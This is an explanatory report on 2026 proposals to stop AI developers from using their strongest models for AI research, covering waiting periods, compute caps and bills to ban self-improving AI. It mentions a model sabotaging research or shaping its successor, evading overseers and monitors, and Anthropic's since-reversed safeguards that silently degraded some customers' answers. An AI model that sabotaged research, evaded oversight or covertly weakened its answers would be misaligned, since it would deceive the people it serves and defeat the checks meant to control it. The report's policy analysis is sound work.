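# Barring AI developers from using their strongest models for AI research: would it slow recursive self-improvement?

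## What the rule would forbid, and where the idea comes from

AI companies use their existing models to help build the next ones. In 2026, researchers, company executives and legislators in the United States proposed rules to limit this. Most of the proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The basic version would let such a company train a new model and use it for many purposes, but not for capabilities research, the work that makes future models more capable. This ban would last for some period or apply above some level of capability. Supporters hope to slow recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable next one. Governments have long barred telephone companies and banks from particular activities, and those cases offer evidence on whether such a rule would hold.

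### The development loop

To develop a new model, researchers think up improvements, such as a change to the model's design or a cleaner mix of training text, and engineers turn them into code. A full training run ties up an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, so they first test each change on small models and include only the changes that work in the full run. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a collection that covers nearly the whole internet. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, often by attempting tasks and having its successful attempts reinforced. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the computing power used in training, a share that many observers expected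 to grow. Researchers then test the model and use the results to come up with the next round of ideas.

An existing model can help at almost all of these steps. It can write the code, run the small experiments, generate or filter training text, grade answers during post-training and test the finished product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one incident, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days. People still chose which problems to pursue, which results to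 trust and when to abandon an approach.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each model shortens the work of building a better successor. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the size of each gain. If good ideas become harder to find, or chips run short, AI can keep helping to build AI without any acceleration. The mathematician I.J. Good called the accelerating case an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected a gradual path in which AI first speeds up researchers, then takes over parts of projects, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with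 academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

How much of the improvement loop runs without people matters as much as how fast it runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by who or what validates an improvement. In some systems, a person reviews each change. Others use an automatic signal, such as a test suite, to validate changes while people audit the outcomes. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements. Nearly all the papers fell into the second group. This offers limited reassurance about frontier developers, because outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish about their practices.

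*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a similar range for the purposes of legislation. At one end are things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data. At the other are future models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI". A legislator therefore has to draw a line through a continuous range of ordinary technical work. A waiting period would bar the use of a model for capabilities research for a fixed time after training. Much of its appeal is that it draws the line by the model's age, so nobody has to decide which research tasks are too dangerous to automate.

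### How the idea reached legislators

People have worried about recursive self-improvement for decades, but the push for rules is recent. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They named no particular rule. They argued that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the means to slow everyone had to come from outside.

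About a week later, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of specific options that included allowing only models at least nine months old to be used for AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The follow-up essay in November proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

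### Older rules of the same family

Regulators can restrict or separate a company's activities in several ways. A line-of-business restriction bars a firm from a named activity. The regional telephone companies created by the 1984 breakup of the American Bell System, for example, could run local networks but could not sell long-distance service. Structural separation requires two activities to be in different firms, or in legally distinct parts of one firm. A 1933 American law largely split deposit-taking and the underwriting of corporate shares and bonds between separate companies. Functional separation lets one firm keep both activities but requires it to run them as walled-off units, with rules on what passes between them. BT, the former British telephone monopoly, did this in 2006 when it set up Openreach to run its local lines and supply rival companies on the same terms as BT's own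 retail business.

In telephony, such rules usually exist because a company's strength in one market can distort another. A company that owns the only line into a customer's home can give a rival a late or poor connection. It can also charge its telephone customers, who have no other provider, for the costs of a venture in a second market, and then undersell its competitors there. In banking, the rules are mostly meant to protect deposits. Losses on securities can make a bank fail, and its depositors have no way to monitor what it does with their money. Where the government insures deposits, taxpayers may bear part of the loss. A bank that sells securities also has a motive to steer its depositors towards the ones it most wants to get rid of.

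A rule against using the strongest models for AI research has the form of a line-of-business restriction, though in most versions a mild one. The Bell companies had to stay out of long-distance service altogether, while a developer under a waiting period could still do capabilities research, just without its newest model.

The AI rule also has a different aim, which is to slow a process inside the firm. The telephone and banking rules dealt with harm that spreads from one business into another and affects rivals, customers or depositors. Amodei calls the AI rule "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In a nuclear reactor, a control rod absorbs neutrons to limit the rate of the chain reaction while the reactor keeps running.

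This changes what counts as success. When the law kept a telephone company out of a market, other firms could supply that market, and regulators accepted or even wanted that outcome. If one AI developer holds back and a competitor does not, the self-improvement loop runs at the competitor. Regulators also could not rely on outside complaints to enforce the rule. A long-distance carrier with a bad connection knew about it and could complain, but internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, involves no customer or rival who would notice a breach.

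Supporters disagree about how much slowing they want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. AI Futures Project also expects benefits besides delay from restricting AI research to older models. The rule would postpone the first opportunity for a capable model to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The public would also probably get access to a new model before the developer's own researchers could rely on it. The rule would have the most effect if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that AI will speed up AI research much should expect its drawbacks to be small.

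### Four choices in every version

Such a rule has to specify whom it binds. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation of frontier AI should apply to large developers, identified for example by their spending on research or computing power, and estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms. The common alternative, a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, has become less effective. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of that year. Automated AI research makes the problem worse, because if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, its successor may need so little computing power to train that the law no longer covers it. Regulating the firm avoids this problem, but a ban on use still has to define the models and uses it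 covers.

The rule could restrict models by age or by capability. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag, under which researchers may use only models that are at least a set number of months old (or no more capable than models of that age), from a freeze, which sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research. Under a lag, the permitted models keep improving, some way behind the frontier, whereas a freeze keeps the limit fixed until someone raises it. A model that finishes training on 1 January would reach capabilities researchers on 15 January under a 14-day lag, in early March under a 60-day lag and in October under a nine-month lag. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it is unclear whether each in a series of modest improvements would start a new wait. Lifland's estimates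 of the proposal's effect assume that each would, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

A rule could define the forbidden uses by their purpose or by their effect. Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities, including work that also serves safety. Much safety research makes models more useful, so the second definition would cover a good deal of it that the first would not. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if developers could exploit them.

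The ban can end on a fixed date for each model, when a regulator raises the permitted level, or when some other condition is met, such as the passage of safety rules. A fixed period is the easiest to administer, but it expires whether or not anyone has made the model safer.

The proposals of 2026 answer these questions as follows:

- Amodei's proposed law would bar frontier developers from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, with an agency free to lengthen the wait substantially.
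- Anthropic's voluntary commitment binds only Anthropic, and keeps each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training.
- The AI Futures Project's age rule would let US frontier developers conduct or assist AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or some similar period.
- A capability freeze, which the same group offers as a more complicated alternative, would bar every model above a set score from AI research until the regulator raised that score.
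- The compute cap, a ceiling on the share of a developer's computing power that may go to capabilities research, leaves researchers free to use any model, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of their proposal, model a 15 percent ceiling from January 2027 as a stopgap until a more durable regime exists.
- A California bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), would put both a compute cap and a waiting period on the five fastest-moving developers, and a state agency would adjust the two limits every quarter.
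- A California package that KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.
- Representative Ro Khanna's planned federal bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.
- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the subject of Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), goes beyond research uses: it would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place.

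## Anthropic's waiting period and its limits on customers

Anthropic restricted the use of its strongest models for AI research twice in 2026. In June it limited what customers could do with a new model, Claude Fable 5, in frontier AI development. On 30 November Amodei announced the 14-day wait for Anthropic's own researchers and called for a law requiring a longer one.

### The proposed law

The waiting period is the fourth of Amodei's five principles for legislation. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, to submit to outside testing, and to give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, likens these evaluators to bank supervisors. Under the fifth principle, the government could block a model that reached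 a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could go further in most areas.

Blocking a model requires someone to decide that it is too dangerous. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects disputes over its use, given the state of risk assessment science. The waiting period would apply without such a decision, even to a model with no known faults.

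The agency's power to lengthen the wait matters because a period chosen for today's models could be too short for more capable ones. Amodei believes that models may soon be capable of "full RSI", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The risk assessments and resident evaluators would give the agency some basis for choosing a longer period.

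The ban is narrow, since it covers only work on future frontier models. As soon as training ended, the developer could still test the model for deception, sell access to it or use it for the company's accounts. Parekh reports that Anthropic's trial also allows safety and security work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the work of finding them. A wait that covered this work would leave the newest and most valuable model less well protected.

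A waiting period also sets no upper limit on capability. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and for relaxing them as safety techniques improve. That proposal is closer to a capability freeze than a waiting period is. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) reads Amodei as worried about how fast AI advances and Altman and Brockman as worried about how far ahead of people it gets.

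### The 14-day trial

Anthropic's trial wait is shorter than the one in the proposed law, but it covers more models. It applies to every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a modest improvement that might not count under the law would still trigger Anthropic's wait. The trial is also easier to abandon, since Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh. However, BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

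Amodei's case for acting alone rests on what Anthropic calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals copy it because recruits and customers start to ask for it. Amodei describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

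Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but doubts that it outweighs the drawbacks. Anthropic has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, but its efforts to lead also push them to go faster. Amodei concedes this tension. Mowshowitz adds that the standard at the "top" of this race is still woefully inadequate, so even rivals who copied it would not be safe.

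### Is 14 days trivial?

Häggström argues with a short calculation that a 14-day wait would gain little time. If there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and all progress stops during each wait, the rule delays that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. Both assumptions favour the rule. Häggström thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate, and researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Gould and Bostock, who note that this model is only slightly behind, estimate that a 14-day wait would cause a total delay of 37 days.

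Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic could give up the project altogether, or adopt the 60 days or more that Amodei recommends for everyone. He says Amodei will not wait that long without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap between the two figures to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the essay appeared.

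The competitive worry has some basis. Amodei, in a passage that Lotz quotes, describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and a 60-day wait looks large compared with such a lead. But the company would lose less than 60 days of progress, and the public would gain less than 60 days of delay, because the researchers would still have the previous model. The less useful that model is compared with the new one, the more the wait would slow the company and the more time the public would gain. It is therefore hard to argue both that a 60-day wait would achieve almost nothing and that it would leave any company adopting it alone too far behind its competitors.

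Amodei, quoted by Reece, argues that the short waiting period prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor, and gives people more time to study the model first. Reece agrees that the wait would limit the recursive part of recursive self-improvement.

Arithmetic supports the first half of this defence. If each new model must wait 14 days before it can contribute to the next, the loop can complete at most 26 cycles a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait four. Developers complete far fewer than 26 cycles a year today because a full training run takes weeks or months. The 14-day wait therefore has little effect now, but it would matter more if the loop sped up. It adds at most 12 percent to a generation that takes 120 days, and up to 70 percent to one that takes 20 days. However, the wait does not limit how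 much each model improves on the last, so a developer could still make large gains in a few cycles.

The second half is weaker. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but some faults appear only when a model works for a long time, keeps memories between tasks or acts as part of a large group of agents. A developer would use the model for automated research under these same conditions.

Lifland takes a middle position, arguing that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would be "non-negligible" and would delay dangerous capabilities by more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run. Lifland also thinks the wait is useful practice, because Anthropic has to work out how to withhold a model from one kind of work while staff use it for others, as every other developer would have to do under Amodei's law. Lifland still wants a wait longer than the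 60 to 90 days.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic's waiting period begins "after training", but training has no obvious end date. Developers save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at many points during the process. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. A developer could use a strong checkpoint for research while training continued, and begin the waiting period only when it declared the final version complete.

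*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published on 11 November, before Amodei's essay, proposes a rule that deals with this problem. The developer computes a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the exact weights, and changing any weight produces a different one. The developer files the hash with an auditor, who can record the date without having the weights. For a set number of days after the filing, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. If a question arises later, the auditor can compute the hash of the model in use and compare it with the filed one. This would not uncover the secret use of a checkpoint that the developer never filed.

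Wang would start with a wait of 10 days and possibly raise it to 90, because more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, finished or not, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but Wang doesn't specify its size. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained a corrected version that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

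The developer could keep training a checkpoint during its waiting period. Wang considered prohibiting this but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted training. Better methods would also accumulate during the pause and could cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

The 10-day starting point in Wang's scheme is shorter than Anthropic's 14 days, but the scheme forbids far more. It bars every internal use except safety testing, so an auditor has to recognise only one kind of permitted work, whereas Amodei's version requires someone to decide whether a task counts as capabilities research. Wang's scheme also prevents the company from using the new model for ordinary business and most security work during the wait.

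Wang's version would also work more like a rolling delay than a single pause. Suppose a developer files a new checkpoint every day under a 10-day rule. After the first 10 days, a checkpoint clears every day, so the one researchers can use is always 10 days behind the newest one.

### The limits on customers

The June restrictions ran in the other direction. Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Its system card, a long document of safety disclosures, described safeguards that would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development", that is, work on large language models at the leading edge. Anthropic would then "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the details in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic listed three methods:

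- prompt modification, which alters the text that the model receives;
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works out an answer;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Fortune (2026) described the measure as a silent switch to a less capable model. The system card instead describes methods that would reduce the performance of the model the customer had chosen. Either way, the customer would get an answer and have no way of knowing that Anthropic had made it worse.

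Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to Willison (2026). Most customers would therefore notice nothing, but the effect on the rest could be large. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would apply to at least 30 percent of their requests. The share would be smaller for organisations that send more traffic than average, as AI laboratories probably do.

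Researchers objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, citing questions about machine-learning chip design as an example. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised the company for applying its safety policies unevenly. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

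Anthropic agreed within days to end the secrecy, telling Wired on 10 June that it would make the safeguards for frontier LLM development visible. In the statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the category of restricted requests, and Willison wrote that dropping the category entirely would have been much better.

Two days later, on 12 June, the United States applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

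The episode shows that a developer can apply a ban on frontier AI research automatically by screening requests as they arrive. Anthropic could in principle screen its own employees' requests the same way during a waiting period. This would be harder because much of their ordinary work is AI development, and the detector would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research that looks very similar.

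In June, however, Anthropic placed no such limit on itself. Its engineers could use the model to build its successor, while outside laboratories received weaker help. The arrangement resembled one familiar to telephone regulators, in which companies gave their rivals poor connections. Experts expected the limits to hinder Chinese laboratories in particular (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*).

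### Howard's reversal

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule on 10 June. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition," Howard (2026) wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." Howard also argued that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, whereas Anthropic's policy let the leader pull further ahead.

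The conclusion does not follow from the rule. Suppose company A has the best model in the world, which scores 100 on some capability scale, and company B's best model scores 95. Howard's rule bars A from using its top model for research, but A still has its researchers, its chips and its previous model, which might score 97. It can use these to build a model that scores 103. The frontier would still advance, though perhaps more slowly than it would have without the rule.

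Company B can move the frontier too. It is allowed to use A's model, the strongest in the world, and with that help it climbs from 95 to 100. Up to this point B is only catching up, and Howard is right that the frontier stays where it is. But nothing stops B from continuing past 100. Once it builds a model that scores 104, it becomes the leader and must stop using its own best model for research. A can then use B's model to build one that scores 108. The best model in the world still helps to build a better one, and the only difference is that the two companies take turns doing the work.

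Any standstill would last only until a rival passed the leader, and according to Amodei the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After that, progress could be faster than under the June arrangement, because several laboratories would be using the strongest model instead of one. The rule would slow progress at the frontier for long only if no rival had the chips or the skill to overtake the leader. It would also reward a company for staying a close second, because that company could use a better research tool than the leader could. Companies would also have a reason to dispute the ranking whenever two models were strong at different things.

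Howard's point about power is stronger. If everyone except the top model's maker can use it, the maker's lead tends to shrink. Howard opposes slowing recursive self-improvement and wants to open it up as widely as possible. Howard meant the proposal mainly as a challenge to Anthropic, on the grounds that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should begin by restricting itself. Anthropic's 14-day trial, announced more than five months later, is a small step toward that.

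A rule would have to bind both the leader and its rivals to slow progress at the frontier. elifland and romeo distinguish lags that apply only inside the developer from "uniform" lags that also apply to outside users. A uniform lag would keep a new model out of everyone's AI research for the same period. Anthropic's two policies would come close to this for a model's first 14 days, if the limits on customers applied to that model. After that, only Anthropic's own researchers could make full use of it for AI research.

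In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes amending Amodei's law so that a developer could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it for that purpose while American companies waited. If the refusals worked, this would remove the main weakness in Howard's plan.

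Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build the next model. But a company may withhold a model because strangers could use it to make a weapon, and that danger is much smaller among its own staff. Patel answers that if a company's monitors cannot catch a user making a weapon, it cannot trust them to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the successor's training. This is persuasive about monitoring, but less so about the filters and legal checks that a public release also needs. Patel counts that extra work as a benefit because it slows the self-improvement loop.

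The gap that Patel wants to close between internal and public models already exists at Anthropic. Brinton, who would also allow only publicly released models in internal research, measured it in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026) using data from the evaluation organisation METR. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points higher on a capability index than its public ones. Counting the period when Fable was unavailable raises the figure to 5.4. Delaying only public release can widen such a gap, and *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes doing so unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

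Anthropic's policies could widen this gap further. Along with the 14-day trial, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A new model could therefore reach Anthropic's capabilities researchers after two weeks while the public waited indefinitely. Under Patel's amendment, the same pause would keep the model from those researchers too. But Patel would let a developer use Mythos internally once Fable was out, so a regulator would still have to decide how closely the public version must match the internal one.

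## What the law requires now, and the bills that would ban self-improving AI

Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, and no law now in force requires anything like it. Rules in California and the European Union require developers to assess and report on the risks of their strongest models, but a company that has done so may start using a new model to develop its successor the same day. In September 2026, members of Congress announced two bills that would ban self-improving AI, at least until the government had written safety rules for it.

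### The rules in force

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the danger that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

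The law does not ban any kind of research, but it requires a company to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote a waiting period into its framework, it would be legally required to observe it, at least until it published an amended version and explained the change. The fine is small for a frontier developer, so the main deterrent would be the public embarrassment of a breach.

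The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. A company that signs the code must assess such a model for several dangers, including loss of human control, and report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting it on the market. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. The AI Office may therefore learn how good a model is at AI research, but the code does not stop the developer from using the model for that research. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it restricts companies least when they keep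 a model for internal use.

President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. Senator Jim Banks backed the order in a letter urging federal agencies to evaluate systems that can improve themselves without human oversight, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. The testing Banks called for would be voluntary. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers the president already holds. The government used one such power, export controls, to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 that same month. Those controls applied based on the user's nationality, regardless of what the model was used for. A general ban on one kind of research would almost certainly need a new statute.

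### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, shared with CNBC a summary of such a statute, which he had not yet introduced. As Stan describes the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary, but it would end only when federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity, so it would be permanent if the agency never approved anything.

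The new agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models and set standards for kill switches and for air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, much like the resident evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

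Unlike SB 53, the bill would put individual employees at risk of prosecution. Anyone who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. None of these offences covers the forbidden research itself. A manager who let a model run all of a company's research, with every log and safeguard switched on, would commit one of these offences only if "deploy" included internal use, which the full text of the bill could clarify.

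### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and the Senate version is S. 5493. It would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's models come much closer to meeting that earlier definition.

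The bill's most relevant provision for AI research is a separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists, according to Reason, is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six characteristics, and the ban on deployment expressly includes internal use.

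The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Thresholds based on computing power are known to miss some efficiently trained models. The precursor ban would partly make up for this, because it would still cover a model below the threshold that had a forbidden trait.

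*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might win Republican votes.

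Sanders told reporters that letting AI companies carry on would be irresponsible when their own leaders admit to losing control. He compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, and thinks slowing down would not be enough, because the driver of a car heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Casar objects to letting each company set limits according to its own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry". The sponsors also present the bill as a check on concentrated wealth. Their September announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes its purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

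Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, publicly supported the bill. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach".

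### Would it ban AI already in use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw models that people use today. The sponsors' own September press release largely supports this. In it, they wrote that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill bans any system with the capacity to automate AI research. They also wrote that models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits the bill bans.

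The sponsors could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means all of it, including the choice of what to study, and that people still make that choice. This is hard to sustain because the wording also covers a capacity to "greatly accelerate" the process. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court might or might not find that this meets the "greatly accelerate" standard. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, and an engineer at a frontier company would struggle to claim ignorance of this risk.

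Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less persuasive, since governments control plutonium and dangerous viruses before anyone gets hurt. But an AI model with the dangerous capability also has useful ones. A model that can debug a hospital's software can also debug a training run. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but a ban on possessing the model would end its medical uses as well as its use in AI research.

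A line-of-business restriction avoids this drawback because it forbids an activity without restricting the tool. Casar's skinny bill could take that form, but when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

### A ban on the research itself

Khanna based the Human Control Over AI Act on talks with AI safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Researchers there have drafted an agreement for such a halt, which the United States and China would lead. It would limit the computing power used for training and track AI chips to check compliance. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

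Limits on training would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable models on the same chips. The draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, the second prohibition could cover a method for training large models on thousands of scattered home computers, even if the method made no model more capable, because inspectors would no longer know where to look.

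Neither prohibition depends on who does the research. The two American bills cover what an AI system does or could do, so a human team that made the same discovery would be free to publish it. Under the draft agreement, the discovery would be illegal whether humans or an AI made it. Nobody would need to measure how much of a project AI did, but the agreement would restrict ordinary scientists far more than either bill would. Verification would be difficult too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents the institute's proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work.

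### Three acts under three definitions

Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The two bills and the draft agreement classify three tasks that a model might do inside a frontier company differently. This comparison rests on an interpretation of short definitions, which courts or regulators could read differently.

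| What the model does | Khanna's bill | Sanders and Casar bill | Draft agreement |
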